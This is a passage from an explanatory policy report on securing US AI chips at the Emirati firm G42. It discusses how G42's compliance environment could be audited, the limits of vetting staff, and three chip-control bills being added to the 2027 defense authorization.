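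G42's license conditions are probably gone, so US export rules no longer seem to require any particular level of security for model weights at G42. Just Security warned that weights might become harder to protect because the US government now had less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

The Federal Register notice for the July rule lets the approved American companies import thermal imaging cameras and similar security equipment for their Emirati data centers under a special exception. G42 does not have that exception, so it may need a license to import cameras to guard its chips, even though it can import the chips without a license.

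### Core42's secure environment

G42 has told the public more about the purpose of the Regulated Technology Environment, the compliance system for its American chips, than about how the system works. There appears to be no public independent audit of it.

An auditor could run a computing job from a test account and check whether it appeared correctly in the records G42 shows to US officials. She could also look for ways around the records, such as an emergency account that lets an administrator start a job without logging it. To test customer screening, she could set up a shell company with a hidden Chinese owner and apply for 5,000 chips. As with the earlier audit of G42's equipment, the result would be more credible if the US government chose the auditor.

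Even a good result would apply only to chips inside the system. G42 could have other machines, so the auditor would have to compare the system's records with a full list of the company's purchases.

### Vetting engineers and technicians

Staff vetting means checking employees' identities, past jobs, debts and outside business interests, and repeating the checks later. It can find a technician who has hidden a second employer or who owes money to someone with an interest in the data center.

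Vetting is especially difficult in the UAE because many of its skilled workers come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the country's AI specialists studied there, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States. To vet an engineer who studied in India and worked in Singapore, an employer in Abu Dhabi has to obtain records from at least those two countries.

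The more basic limit is that an honest engineer can pass every check and later leave for a Chinese company. An employer can reduce the knowledge she takes with her by dividing up the work. For example, the people who replace failed parts don't need to know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together. But someone has to know this, and a contract that restricts that person's next job may be hard to enforce in China.

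US law offers limited protection for know-how. The July rule made some transfers easier by letting companies that qualify for the special exception share certain controlled technology with Emirati nationals without a license. That permission does not cover a Chinese engineer in the same office, but the license requirement for chips never covered know-how.

Background checks on employees would probably not have prevented the alleged transfer of missile software either. G42 reportedly supplied it as a company, and such checks don't protect against transfers that managers approve.

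### The three chip-control bills

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some of these checks by law. Its leaders planned to add three chip-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, matters most for data centers abroad. The original bill would have required security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

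Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting when chips sent to any foreign country are diverted, so G42's license-free status would not exempt it.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signal-delay checks as mechanisms Commerce could choose from. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sees this flexibility as an advantage because inspections could cover data centers not connected to the internet. But it also means the bill could achieve very little, since Commerce could accept a signed statement from G42 that its chips were still in Abu Dhabi, leaving Washington to rely on G42's word much as before.

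The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's technical staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this or put it in writing. Still, its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

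Nvidia has also objected to "backdoors" and "kill switches", meaning hidden ways into a chip and ways to disable it remotely. The concern is reasonable, because a hacker who took over a kill switch could shut down a hospital's computers or an entire data center. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill forbids these features, but the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* a kill switch. Either way, the bill would give a regulator who learned that a chip was in Shenzhen no way to turn it off.

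The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales. The bill also includes language against Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers, the part most relevant to G42. The bill could give BIS's November rule on rentals a firmer legal basis, and Nvidia has said it supports legislation for that purpose.

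Nvidia had opposed a similar measure in 2025, when it lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove it from the defense bill. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Jim Banks, the sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, accused the company of spending $5 million to fight his bill.

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make advanced chips, so it would not check a host country directly. It would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. If the bill slowed Chinese chipmaking, Huawei would find it harder to replace Nvidia in the Gulf, but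 Chinese companies would also have more reason to smuggle or rent American chips.

In July, when lawmakers moved to put all three measures in the defense bill, Beijing criticized the chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version that month, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

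Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3, shortly before the hearing where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

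As of December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills but had not released the final text, and Congress had not voted on it.
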